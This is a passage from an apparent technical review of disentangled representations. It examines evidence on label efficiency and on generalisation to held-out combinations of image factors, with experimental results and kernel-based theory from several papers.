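With six factors and p = 0.5, 30 tasks bring this below 1%. In the example with 1,000 factors, if each task uses three on average, the same guarantee takes about 6,150 tasks. Sparser tasks each need fewer labels once we have the factors, but it takes more tasks to find the factors.

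### What happened in practice

The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and a known number of relevant factors for each, and its optimisation problem is intractable to solve exactly. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore replaced the limit on the number of coordinates with an L1-type penalty. They also normalised the code, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the code larger and the weights smaller.

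They tested this on the Shapes3D images, which have six factors. Each task's label was a noisy weighted sum of a random subset of the factors. They scored each code by pairing its coordinates with the factors and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. With uncorrelated factors, the L1 method scored 0.99, against 0.63 for training without a penalty. With a correlation of 0.9 between factors, it scored 0.96, while an L2 version scored 0.79. Adding ICA to the L2 version failed under strong correlation, as expected, since ICA assumes the factors are independent.

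Nearly all the codes predicted the factors well through a linear map, so the methods differed mainly in how closely their axes matched individual factors. The penalty strength is hard to set because accuracy on held-out data looks the same whether or not the code mixes the factors. The scores for the L1 method use the best penalty strength, and the paper leaves open how to choose it without knowing the factors.

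Mild violations of the assumptions did little harm. The method still worked well when the task weights came from a Laplace distribution, which makes many weights small but none exactly zero. Disentanglement also remained reasonably high when factors always appeared in the same pairs, although the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. But when every task used all six factors, the L1 method did poorly, and the L2 version did better.

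These experiments show that training on sparse tasks can produce a disentangled code, but they don't show that the whole process saves labels. Every task came with 50 labelled examples, and the researchers generated new tasks throughout training. The labels saved on a later task have to be weighed against all the labels used to train the encoder, so the approach makes most sense where labels for many related tasks already exist.

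The paper's test on photographs is less informative. On *mini*ImageNet, with five classes per task and five labelled images per class, sparse heads, which ignore some coordinates, were as accurate as ordinary ones up to a sparsity of about 30% and less accurate beyond that. Nobody knows the true factors of these photographs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the code was disentangled.

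### Single-concept features and wrong labels

*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a larger benefit on photographs, though under unusual conditions. It studied monosemantic features, which are coordinates that each respond to a single concept. The baseline was a ResNet-18 image network trained by contrastive learning, which, like BYOL, matches the codes of altered copies of an image. The paper used two methods to obtain monosemantic features. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) forces every coordinate to be zero or positive during training, which leaves most of them at zero. A sparse autoencoder, applied after training, rewrites each image's code using 2,048 learned features, of which only 256 are active.

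They then froze each code and trained a linear probe on it, with a given share of the labels randomly replaced by wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images from ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes.

| Wrong training labels | Contrastive baseline | Sparse autoencoder | NCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
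| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The single-concept features brought no gain with clean labels, but NCL was 13.7 points ahead when 90% of the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes, NCL lost 1.7 points with clean labels and gained 9.2 when 90% were wrong.

Even with 90% label noise, the right label is the most common one, because each image keeps its true label with probability 10% and gets each of the 99 wrong labels with probability about 0.9%. A probe can learn the right answer by averaging over many images, provided that it doesn't fit the individual errors. NCL therefore probably helps by reducing overfitting, which is also the problem with too few labels. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network and kept its features non-negative. With 10% of the training images, this improved accuracy by 3.9 points. Accuracy on the training images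 was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, as we would expect if the network was memorising less.

The gain on real images probably comes from the effects of setting most coordinates to zero. Unlike a rotation, this changes the distances between images, and it may remove small activations that a probe could otherwise use to memorise wrong labels. The sparsity argument is a less likely explanation because the probe was an ordinary linear classifier, and the paper reports no L1 penalty on it. By Ng's argument, the choice of axes makes little or no difference to such a classifier, so a rotated copy of the NCL features should have done about as well.

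The measure of single-concept features also closely resembles the classification task. Zhang and colleagues scored a coordinate by the share of images activating it that came from the most common class among them. They found that the strongest coordinate scored higher for images that the probe classified correctly than for those it got wrong. But a coordinate that responds to one class is nearly a classifier for that class, so this result is only weak evidence about features for concepts such as colour or position, which many classes share.

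### A toy model of the gain

To explain the results, Zhang and colleagues analysed a model with two concepts, x₁ and x₂. Each is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if x₁ is larger than x₂. They compared a single-concept feature, x₁, with a mixed one, x₁ − x₂, using the criterion

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature within each class. With clean labels, the mixed feature wins by 10.2 to 6.2. Noise lowers J faster for the mixed feature, and once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the single-concept feature has the higher J.

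The reversal depends on the units. If we double a feature, the numerator of J doubles but the denominator quadruples, so J halves even though the feature is just as useful. At 25% noise, J is 2.10 for x₁ and 2.09 for the mixed feature x₁ − x₂, so halving the mixed feature would put it far ahead. If we divide by √(σ₀σ₁) instead, the units no longer matter, and the mixed feature leads at the same noise level, with 0.88 against 0.65 for x₁.

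The comparison also conflates whether a feature is mixed with how much information it carries about the label. The label is the sign of x₁ − x₂, so the mixed feature determines it completely, while the best rule based on x₁ alone is right only about 77% of the time. With enough examples, random label errors below 50% don't change the best rule for either feature. Any advantage for x₁ would have to come from overfitting to a small sample, which J doesn't measure because it describes the full distribution. The theorem also covers only two classes and noise below 50%, whereas the largest gains in the experiments came with 100 classes and 90% noise.

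A larger simulation in the same paper, with 40 concepts and 20 coordinates, did find that mixed features were more accurate on clean data and single-concept features were more accurate on noisy data. But the two sets of features again held different information, because the single-concept features kept only 20 of the concepts. A more direct test would be to train probes on the NCL features and on a rotated copy of them, with and without an L1 penalty. If single-concept axes matter in themselves, the rotation should reduce accuracy only when the penalty is present.

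## Held-out combinations of shape, colour and position

The tests of label efficiency mostly used the same combinations of factors in training and test images. Testing the second claimed benefit, generalisation to new combinations, requires leaving some combinations out of training. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) did this with autoencoders in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. Their models could draw a missing combination only if training had covered very similar ones, and more disentangled models did no better.

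### Three ways to leave images out

In their easiest test, recombination-to-element, Montero and colleagues divided each of the five dSprites factors into three bins, giving 243 cells, and removed one cell from the training data. That cell held ellipses in the bottom-right corner within one range of sizes and one range of rotations. Training still included similar ellipses slightly further left or turned a little more.

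Recombination-to-range leaves out of training every image that combines two particular values, whatever the other factors are. For example, ellipses and hearts appear everywhere in the training images, but squares appear only in the left half, whatever their size or rotation. "Square" and "right" both occur in training, but the model has to combine them.

In extrapolation, the training data lacks a whole range of one factor. For example, no shapes appear in the right half of the image. A disentangled code gives little reason to expect success here, because the test positions are new values rather than new combinations of familiar ones.

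On dSprites these three splits remove about 0.4%, 17% and 50% of the images, so the harder tests also leave less to learn from.

### What the autoencoders drew

Montero and colleagues trained a VAE, β-VAEs with β = 8 and 12, and three versions of FactorVAE, which penalises dependence between the code's coordinates more directly. These models varied widely in how well they disentangled the factors, but none did so perfectly. The researchers therefore also trained a decoder on its own, with the true factors as input.

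Every model, whatever its disentanglement score, reconstructed the missing ellipses but failed on the missing squares and on extrapolation. The pattern was the same on Shapes3D, where the recombination-to-range split removed oblong objects in half of the hues. When they failed, entangled models tended to produce a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones produced a shape that had occurred there in training, such as an ellipse instead of a square.

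The decoder given the true factors had a lower pixel error on the missing combinations than the other models, but it still drew the wrong shape. An ellipse covers most of the pixels of a square of similar size, so the average error can be fairly low even when the shape is wrong. Because this decoder was given the true factors, imperfect disentanglement cannot explain the failure. Liang and colleagues later studied why decoders fail here.

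Copying an image might be too easy a task to teach a model how factors combine, so the researchers designed a composition task. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and must draw the first image with the shape of the second. Models trained this way became quite disentangled, with scores between 0.71 and 0.96, but generalised no better. On the recombination-to-range split, the reconstruction loss was 50 in training and 346 on the missing combinations. On the extrapolation split, it was 32 in training and more than 19,000 in testing.

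### Encoder or decoder

In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues asked whether autoencoders fail on new combinations because the encoder gives them the wrong code or because the decoder produces the wrong image from the right code.

To know where the right code lies, they needed highly disentangled models, which they obtained with a version of the composition task. The model combines the two images' codes, c₁ and c₂, by the rule

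c_out = c₁ ⊙ (1 − q) + c₂ ⊙ q,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and q is 1 for the coordinate named in the instruction and 0 elsewhere. Only one coordinate changes, so the model can draw the correct answer only if that coordinate controls the requested factor and nothing else. A VAE trained this way on dSprites had a disentanglement score of 1.00. Its reconstruction loss was still 7.5 on training images and 367 on squares in the right half.

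The encoder had already shifted the codes for the missing combinations towards codes used in training, so a square on the right received roughly the code of another shape on the right. To rule out an influence from the decoder, Montero and colleagues trained encoders directly on the true factor values, with no decoder, and the codes shifted in the same way. Encoders also failed when the researchers retrained them on the reduced data to match a frozen decoder that had learned from every combination. Together with the 2021 decoder experiment, these results mean that either the encoder or the decoder can fail on its own.

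The split may explain the encoder's error. In the training data, an object on the right is never a square, so position helps to predict shape. Relying on this causes no errors in training, so training doesn't correct it.

The models had high disentanglement scores on the combinations in the training data, but a representation can separate the factors on those images and mix them on others. If disentanglement requires separation on all images, these encoders were not disentangled. But then an encoder's success on new combinations is part of the definition of disentanglement and can't also count as a benefit of it.

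### Factors that share pixels

Some earlier studies had reported successes, and Montero and colleagues suspected that these depended on which factors were involved. Floor colour and wall colour in Shapes3D affect different pixels, whereas shape and position together determine the colour of the same pixels. The team repeated the experiment with both kinds of combination. The table shows the results for a Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE that constrains the overall distribution of codes instead of the distribution for each image. MPI3D consists of images of objects on a robot arm.

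| Left out of training | Same pixels? | Training error | Test error | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: squares on the right | yes | 2.3 | 44.9 | 0.92 |
| Shapes3D: blue and purple pills | yes | 5.9 | 214.4 | 1.00 |
| Shapes3D: warm floors with cold walls | no | 5.1 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| MPI3D: cylinders in half of the arm's vertical-axis positions | yes | 2.1 | 4.6 | 0.68 |
| MPI3D: cylinders and spheres on a salmon background | no | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.70 |

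When each factor has its own pixels, a model can read the wall colour from the wall without learning how it combines with the floor colour. The amount of missing data could also explain the Shapes3D results, where the successful split removed about 6% of the combinations and the failed one about 12%, but not the MPI3D results, where the successful split removed more (about a sixth, against an eighth). Both MPI3D splits involve shape, so the difficulty of shape alone doesn't explain why only one failed.

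Sharing pixels doesn't always cause failure, though. One dataset in the paper contains a single circle that varies only in horizontal and vertical position, which both affect the same pixels. With the middle of the image left out, the encoder placed the missing circles correctly and the loss rose only from 116 to 158. With the top-right corner left out, where training examples don't surround the gap on every side as they do in the middle, the loss rose from 114 to 4,313. When the researchers added a second shape and left only one shape out of the middle, the encoder failed again. Success therefore seems to depend on how the factors combine and how well the training data surround the gap. For some restricted kinds of combination, theorists can prove that a model will succeed.

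### More models and random splits

Supervision might have helped the autoencoders, which learn from images with few or no labels. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) compared 17 approaches in more than 2,000 models. The approaches included the β-VAE, three methods that learn from related pairs of images or similar extra information, supervised networks with various built-in symmetries, and large networks pretrained on photographs. The models had to predict the true factors from an image, which tests only encoders. The images came from dSprites, Shapes3D, the real photographs in MPI3D, and a set of artificial portraits that vary in age, smile and hair colour.

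Their splits left out a corner of the factor grid, values in the middle of a factor's range (for example, training on small and large hearts and testing on medium ones), or values at the end of the range. None of the approaches generalised well, and performance was much worse on the more realistic images than on the simplest ones. When a factor took a value outside the training range, models tended to predict a value inside it. They still predicted the other factors fairly accurately if only one factor was outside its training range. Schott and colleagues point out that the identifiability guarantees behind the weakly supervised methods cover only the training distribution, so they may not hold for new combinations.

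Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, chose their held-out combinations at random. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe and reuse this design in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*. An encoder trains on a random tenth of Shapes3D or MPI3D, a linear predictor learns the factors from 500 labelled codes, and the remaining nine tenths are the test set. Xu and colleagues found that better disentangled VAEs generalised no better, and sometimes worse. When Yang and colleagues ran the test on Shapes3D, FactorVAE reached 39% accuracy on new combinations and β-TCVAE, a similar method, reached 47%.

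These low scores are surprising because a random split is an easy test. Each Shapes3D image has 51 neighbours that differ from it in a single factor, and a random tenth of the data contains about five of them. The test therefore resembles recombination-to-element, which every autoencoder in the 2021 study passed. The difference probably arises because a linear predictor trained with 500 labels will do badly if the factors are hard to read linearly from the code, even when the encoder handles new combinations well.

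Yang and colleagues' checks with artificial codes show that success on this test depends little on whether each factor has its own axis. When they multiplied the true factors by a random invertible matrix, the disentanglement score dropped from 0.99 to 0.18, but accuracy on new combinations stayed at about 100%. We would expect this from Ng's argument, since neither of the linear predictors they used favours individual axes. In a second check, they kept the factors separate but rescaled and shifted the test codes differently from the training codes. Disentanglement stayed at 0.99, but accuracy fell to 75%. To generalise, the encoder has to give "red" the same code in new combinations as in old ones, and the disentanglement score can stay high even when it does not.

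### A vector for each factor

Yang and colleagues argued that the negative results came from representing each factor with a single number. They changed three methods to use a vector per factor, and changed a fourth, VCT, from vectors to single numbers. The Shapes3D results follow, with disentanglement measured by DCI and accuracy on new combinations.

| Method | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors | Accuracy, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors |
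|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 39% | 96% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 47% | 98% |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90% | 98% |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 58% | 80% |

Vectors improved accuracy every time, and did so on MPI3D too. But it is hard to credit disentanglement for this, because the largest drop in DCI came with one of the largest gains in accuracy. Size is a simpler explanation, since a plain autoencoder, with no pressure to separate factors, also generalised better as its code grew from 10 numbers to 320. Yang and colleagues showed that copying each learned number several times leaves the scores unchanged, so extra inputs alone don't raise the linear predictor's scores. But a wider code can still hold more information and make it more accessible, as Eastwood and colleagues had found for plain autoencoders.

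Among vector models of the same type, those with higher disentanglement scores classified factor values more accurately. Within each type, the correlation between disentanglement scores and R² was zero or slightly negative.

### Vision transformers and the trouble with correlations

The clearest positive correlation comes from Lepori and colleagues' work, described earlier, on judging whether two objects are the same. They fine-tuned vision transformers on images in which each shape came in only two colours, then tested them on other pairings. The models started from either random weights or one of five kinds of pretraining, including CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers scored disentanglement by how often transplanting shape or colour information changed a model's answer as it should. Models with higher scores were more accurate on the new shape–colour pairs.

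The six kinds of model are a small sample and differ in much besides disentanglement. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data may explain why CLIP and DINOv2 do so well. More data could improve both the separation of shape from colour and the accuracy on new pairs, without one causing the other. The disentanglement score also tracked accuracy on familiar pairs and on entirely new shapes and colours, as we would expect if it partly measured general competence. The score depends on the model's final answer, so a model that represents each object well but compares objects badly will get a low score.

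A correlation across trained models between generalisation and a score that depends on the axes, such as DCI, does not show that the position of the axes causes the generalisation. As in the earlier rotation argument, we can rotate a trained autoencoder's code and make the decoder undo the rotation first. The autoencoder then draws exactly the same pictures, including those of held-out combinations, but its DCI score can fall from 1 to 0. So if disentangled autoencoders do reconstruct new combinations better, the position of the axes in the finished code can't be the reason. The axes could have influenced what the decoder learned during training, or the training method could have improved separation and generalisation independently.

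A missing correlation is just as ambiguous, because the blur that comes with a higher β could hide a real benefit of disentanglement. The decoder trained on true factors avoids this problem, because its input is both complete and disentangled. But that experiment, unlike the experiment by Lachapelle and colleagues, has no rotated copy of the factors as a control.

Lepori and colleagues also changed disentanglement directly by training transformers from scratch with an extra loss that forced shape into one half of an early layer's code and colour into the other. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.0% to 86.1%, which is better causal evidence than the correlation. But accuracy on familiar pairs rose more, from 76.5% to 94.6%, so the loss mainly helped the models learn the task. The loss also used shape and colour labels that the ordinary models lacked. A different loss, which encouraged the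 network to process each object before comparing them, reached 92.3% on new pairs without explicitly separating shape from colour.

### Separate networks and codes built by hand

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 supervised models, including recent architectures such as ConvNeXt and Swin transformers, on six image sets. They set the difficulty by choosing how many factor values a test image must share with its nearest training image, and kept the amount of training data fixed. This removes a weakness of the 2021 splits, in which models given harder tests also had less training data.

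On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models reached nearly 100% accuracy when test images had to share at least two relevant values with a training image. Accuracy dropped clearly when they had to share only one. No model generalised to values absent from its training data. Newer supervised networks therefore still show the failures seen in 2021 and 2022. Pretraining on photographs generally made results worse, even though pretrained transformers had done best in Lepori and colleagues' comparison.

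Changing the architecture helped more. Networks with a separate subnetwork for each factor beat the best ordinary architecture by 21 percentage points on average. With a ResNet-18 as the base, accuracy on new combinations rose from 42% to 71% on MPI3D, and from 11% to 76% on I-RAVEN, a set of shapes from visual puzzles. The separate subnetworks add three to six times the base model's parameter count, which could itself explain some of the gain. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore built a smaller version that separates only the first layer and the final classifiers. It adds at most 16% to the size of the model and still reached 54% on MPI3D and 66% on I-RAVEN.

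Since the training images and labels were the same, this is fairly strong evidence that some form of separation improves generalisation. The separation here is in the computation, where a mistake about colour never changes the first layer used for shape. This kind of separation requires labels for every factor and differs from giving each factor its own axis in a shared code.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, went further and built the separation into the code by hand. They represent an object as

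O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ,

where rⱼ is a vector for a slot such as "colour", fⱼ is a vector for its value such as "red", and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The slot vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying O by the vector for "colour" returns the colour and nothing else. A model can then replace one value without disturbing the others.

On a version of the composition task, one layer built on this principle had a lower error on held-out combinations, such as red squares, than one layer of ordinary attention or a residual network. It kept this advantage when the researchers made factors interact, and they claim that no earlier architecture had generalised this well in that setting. However, their interactions are much simpler than those in images. To make scale and position interact, they add one entry to the code that holds the sum of the two. The model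 also receives the factor values directly instead of an image, so it never has to recognise a square in a place where training had shown only other shapes, which the encoders of 2022 failed to do.

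## Why a network given the true factors can still fail on new combinations

The decoder that Montero and colleagues trained on the true factors still drew the wrong shape for held-out combinations. Liang and colleagues looked for the reason in a simpler task. Their decoder receives two exact coordinates, x and y, and must draw a single bright spot at that position in a small image, typically 28 × 28 pixels. They left a square region of positions out of training, in either the centre or a corner of the image. Every x value and every y value still occurred in training, but no combination inside the square did.

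### Several spots instead of one

The researchers encoded the coordinates in four ways. A one-hot code represents each coordinate as a list of 0s with a single 1 marking its value. A bump code blurs that 1 over its neighbours, and a positional code uses waves of several frequencies. A ramp code uses one unit per coordinate, whose activity rises with the coordinate's value. In all four, separate units represent x and y, so the input is disentangled by construction. The first three also represent each factor as a vector, as Yang and colleagues had recommended.

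None of the codes enabled the decoder to draw single spots throughout the missing square. The decoder could draw a spot near the edge of the square if the spot overlapped the region used in training. Further in, it drew several spots at once. A convolutional decoder with about 315,000 parameters and a fully connected one of similar size both failed.

The extra spots lined up with the requested x or the requested y. Liang and colleagues found that the output was roughly a sum of two others:

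D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y),

where D is the decoder, and x̄ and ȳ are averages of the codes used in training. The first term blends training images that share the requested x, and the second blends those that share the requested y. So the decoder did use the two coordinates separately, but it combined whole training images when it should have found the one point where the coordinates meet.

*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) also tested better-separated inputs, this time in diffusion models, which are larger generators that produce images by removing noise step by step, guided by a description. Replacing the description's encoder with a more disentangled one improved accuracy on new combinations only marginally, and longer training didn't help.

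### Mixing from layer to layer

To see what happened to the coordinates inside the decoder, Liang and colleagues took two measurements at every layer. One was how well a linear probe could recover x and y. The other was a factorisation score based on small movements of the spot. Let Jₓ be the change in a layer's activations per small step in x, and J_y the change per small step in y. The score is

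1 − |Jₓ · J_y| / (|Jₓ|² + |J_y|²).

It equals 1 when the two steps change the layer in perpendicular directions. It falls to its lowest possible value, 0.5, when both steps change the layer by the same amount along the same line.

Both measures declined gradually with depth in the convolutional decoders. The factorisation score dropped more steeply in shallow decoders with the ramp code, probably because these decoders had to expand two numbers into an image within a few layers. The loss of factorisation was smoother but larger in the fully connected decoders. The researchers also measured how much each layer stretched the space of positions, and found strong distortion in the left-out region.

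Drawing an image does not require this decline. Away from the edges, moving a spot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular directions, and a linear probe can read the spot's position from the pixels. A perfect decoder would therefore score well on both measures at its last layer.

But distortion can't fully explain the failure, because another experiment in the same paper produced a similar failure without it. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten "4" at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, the network blended the images at 160 and 200 degrees, although its internal representations stayed smooth. Blending memorised images seems to be the more general problem, and it occurs even when only one factor varies.

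### Two remedies

The first remedy changes the decoder. Each value of x and each value of y gets its own N × N grid of numbers, where N is the width of the image. Later layers turn these grids into the image. One penalty pushes each grid towards a few simple patterns, each the product of a row profile and a column profile. A second penalises variation along the length of those profiles.

With both penalties, the grids developed horizontal or vertical bands, and the decoder drew spots correctly in the missing region, even when that region was a corner. Without penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on the training region and the highest on the missing one. The first penalty alone helped slightly, and the second alone helped a lot but raised the training error. The result depends on how well the penalties suit the task, since a profile that doesn't vary along one axis is a stripe,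 and two crossing stripes mark a position.

The second remedy adds images of stripes to the training data without changing the architecture. There are N vertical stripes, one for each x, and N horizontal stripes, one for each y. A decoder trained only on stripes drew a cross when given both coordinates, even in the missing corner. When the training data also included some spots from outside the corner, the decoder drew spots inside the corner too.

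When a decoder was trained only on images of spots, the number of images it needed to place 90% of the spots correctly grew roughly as N³, where N is the image's width in pixels. When the training set also included images of stripes, 2N stripes and about 7N spots were enough, or 56 stripes and about 196 spots for an image 28 pixels wide. Doubling the width doubles the number of training images needed with stripes, but multiplies the number needed without them by about eight.

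Units in the early layers of the stripe-trained decoder responded to stripes and units in later layers to spots, which suggests that the decoder makes each spot from two crossing stripes. Adding two stripes of brightness 1 gives 2 where they cross and 1 elsewhere along them, so subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the crossing. A convolutional network applies the same operation everywhere in the image, so it can learn this step outside the missing corner and use it inside.

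Liang and colleagues conclude that the network has to represent the separate factors in the space of the output image, and that an abstract code is not enough. But part of the gain from training on stripes may come from learning that pixels deep inside the missing region can be bright. If that region is larger than a spot, those pixels are dark in every training image that contains only spots, whereas stripes light them up. Training on diagonal stripes would help to separate the two explanations, because they light the same pixels without isolating x or y.

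### Predictions from similarity

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, derived limits on what a network can do with new combinations when its internal features stay fixed. Their theory uses kernels. A kernel K(x, x′) is a number that measures how similar two inputs are, computed as the inner product of their feature vectors. A kernel model predicts by adding up similarities to the training examples:

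f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where training sets the weights aᵢ so that the model fits the training data. This describes more than a special class of simple models. For networks that are very wide or start with large weights, as *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) explains, a kernel model gives an accurate account of the whole course of training.

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. A disentangled code with a one-hot block for each factor has this property, and so does any rotated copy of it. The models they study are rotationally invariant in Ng's sense, so the theory predicts the same failures for both codes.

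Their main theorem states that such a model is "conjunction-wise additive". For a new input, its prediction is a sum of values, one for each factor value and each combination of factor values that the input shares with some training example. With two factors, a new combination shares only single values with the training data, so

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

On training inputs, the model has an extra term, f₁₂(z₁, z₂), which lets it fit any training data. This term is absent for a new pair (z₁, z₂). Additive decoders, which build an image as a sum of parts, have a related restriction by design.

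This helps explain the extra spots. A pixel should be bright only when both x and y match, so its correct brightness is the product of a term that depends on x and a term that depends on y. Adding two such terms instead makes the pixel partly bright when either one matches, much like the blend of images that Liang and colleagues observed.

Some tasks are impossible for a sum. Suppose six items belong to two hidden classes, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the model must judge whether two items belong together. From A = B and B = C it should infer A = C. If the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new, then

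f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

because both sides contain the same four values. But the left side should be positive and the right side negative. Ranking items is possible, by contrast, because the answer can be the difference between two ranks, which is a sum of one term per item.

### Three corners of a square

A small example shows how the theorem works. Inputs are pairs (x₁, x₂) in which each entry is −1 or 1, and we leave (1, 1) out of training. The kernel is the inner product plus a bonus c for identical inputs:

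K(x, x′) = x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ + c·[x = x′].

The bracket is 1 if the two inputs are the same and 0 otherwise. The bonus lets the model store a separate correction for each training input, and a larger c makes this easier.

Let the target first be x₁ + x₂, so the training values are −2 at (−1, −1) and 0 at the other two corners. The input (−1, −1) has similarity 2 + c to itself and 0 to the others, so its weight is a = −2/(2 + c). The other two weights are 0. The new input (1, 1) has similarity −2 to (−1, −1), and the prediction is

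f(1, 1) = −2a = 4/(2 + c).

The correct value is 2, but the model predicts this only at c = 0. At c = 2, it predicts 1.

Now let the target be the product x₁·x₂, so the training values are 1 at (−1, −1) and −1 at the other two corners. If c = 0, the model can't fit these values, because it must give opposite answers for (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If c is above 0, it fits all three, and the weight of (−1, −1) is 1/(2 + c). The other two corners have zero similarity to (1, 1), so

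f(1, 1) = −2/(2 + c).

The correct value is 1, so the prediction has the wrong sign for every such c. The table splits each prediction at c = 2 into the stored correction and the part that comes from the separate factors.

| Input | Target x₁ + x₂ | Target x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| (1, 1), left out | 1, should be 2 | −0.5, should be 1 |

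For the sum, half of the answer at (−1, −1) comes from a stored correction, and no correction exists for (1, 1). More training data of the right kind would reduce this error. For the product, the factor part is the wrong kind of function because it is additive. Adding a constant to the kernel doesn't help, since any additive function that fits the three training corners exactly must give −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 at (1, 1), where the product is 1.

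### Memorisation and shortcuts

Lippl and Stachenfeld call the error on the sum a "memorization leak". Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and spreading an answer over all available features takes smaller weights than using only the features for single factors. If some features respond to specific pairs, they supply part of the answer during training, and that part is missing for new pairs.

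They derived the size of the error for a larger version of the task, where each factor has a hidden value and the target is the sum of the two values. The training data contain every pair in which at least one member comes from a chosen set of p values. Let s be the share of the similarity that comes from each single factor, so that 1 − 2s comes from the pair. If both the full range of values and the chosen set average to zero, the model multiplies every correct answer on new pairs by

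m = p·s / (1 + (p − 2)·s).

With s = 0.5, m is 1 and there is no error. With s = 0.4, m is 0.67 for one chosen value and 0.89 for four. It doesn't matter whether the new values lie between the training values or beyond them. Depth makes the problem worse. In a very deep network with random weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, almost all the similarity comes from the full combination, so the network works like a look-up table.

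The other failure comes from learning a shortcut. In one task, a context cue determines which of two features decides the answer. The hardest version leaves out of training every case where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. The cue alone predicts two thirds of the training answers but gives the wrong answer on every held-out case. Whether a kernel model used this shortcut depended on the depth and type of the network the kernel was derived from, and its accuracy on the held-out cases was either 100% or 0%. When training left out fewer cases, the cue predicted only 9/16 of the answers and most kernels succeeded.

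A shortcut can arise even when the model only has to report one factor. In the three-corner example, if the target is x₁, guessing the opposite of x₂ is right for two of the three training inputs. Similarly, position helped to predict shape when squares were missing from the right of the dSprites images. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that such sensitivity to the training data and the network could explain why studies of disentanglement have so often produced conflicting results.

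### Tests on deep networks

Versions of the addition and context tasks built from pairs or triples of images tested whether trained networks behave in the same way. Convolutional networks received handwritten digits, while residual networks and vision transformers received photographs of objects. An additive formula described the networks' answers to new combinations well. On the addition task, the answers were too small by a roughly constant factor. This error shrank when the training data covered more values and when the two images were further apart. Greater distance makes it harder for a convolutional network to form features for specific pairs. On the hardest context task, all three kinds of network did worse than chance.

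The theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their exact size. The convolutional networks' similarities changed substantially during training, so the assumption of fixed features didn't hold for them.

The theory's predictions are less accurate for codes learned by disentanglement methods. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested 1,800 models from the dSprites part of Locatello and colleagues' study. No type of model could generalise the same-class judgement, as the theorem predicts, but s did not predict the error on addition. These codes only partly met the theory's assumption, because similarity in them depended on much besides the number of shared factor values.

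### When the network learns its features

A network that changes its features during training can avoid the restriction to sums. In the same-class task, Lippl and Stachenfeld found that networks with very small initial weights generalised correctly, while those with large initial weights, which behave like kernel models, failed. Small initial weights favour solutions with few distinct features, so the same hidden unit can respond to both (A, B) and (B, C). That unit ends up with the same weights for A, B and C, so it also responds to the new pair (A, C).

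Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found a similar contrast when networks had to judge whether two symbols were identical, including symbols absent from training. Networks that learned features needed few training symbols, however long the vectors that represented them. For kernel-like networks, the number needed could grow with the square of the vector length. Tong and Pehlevan also worked out a solution with four hidden units, two that respond to the sum of the inputs and two that respond to their difference. For inputs of ±1, a version of it computes the product exactly:

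x₁·x₂ = ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

So a network can represent the rule that the kernel model failed on, but it wouldn't necessarily learn that rule from three corners. The unit that has to respond at (1, 1) is inactive at all three training inputs, so training can't adjust its weights. The three answers also fit another simple rule, "1 if both entries are −1, and −1 otherwise", which gives −1 at the fourth corner. In the same-class task, other pairs supply the evidence that these three corners lack.

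Some of the earlier failures also persist when networks learn features. On the hardest context task, Lippl and Stachenfeld's feature-learning networks still relied on the cue. On addition, their answers were still too small when every training pair contained 0, but exactly right when every pair contained −4 or 4, the two ends of the range.

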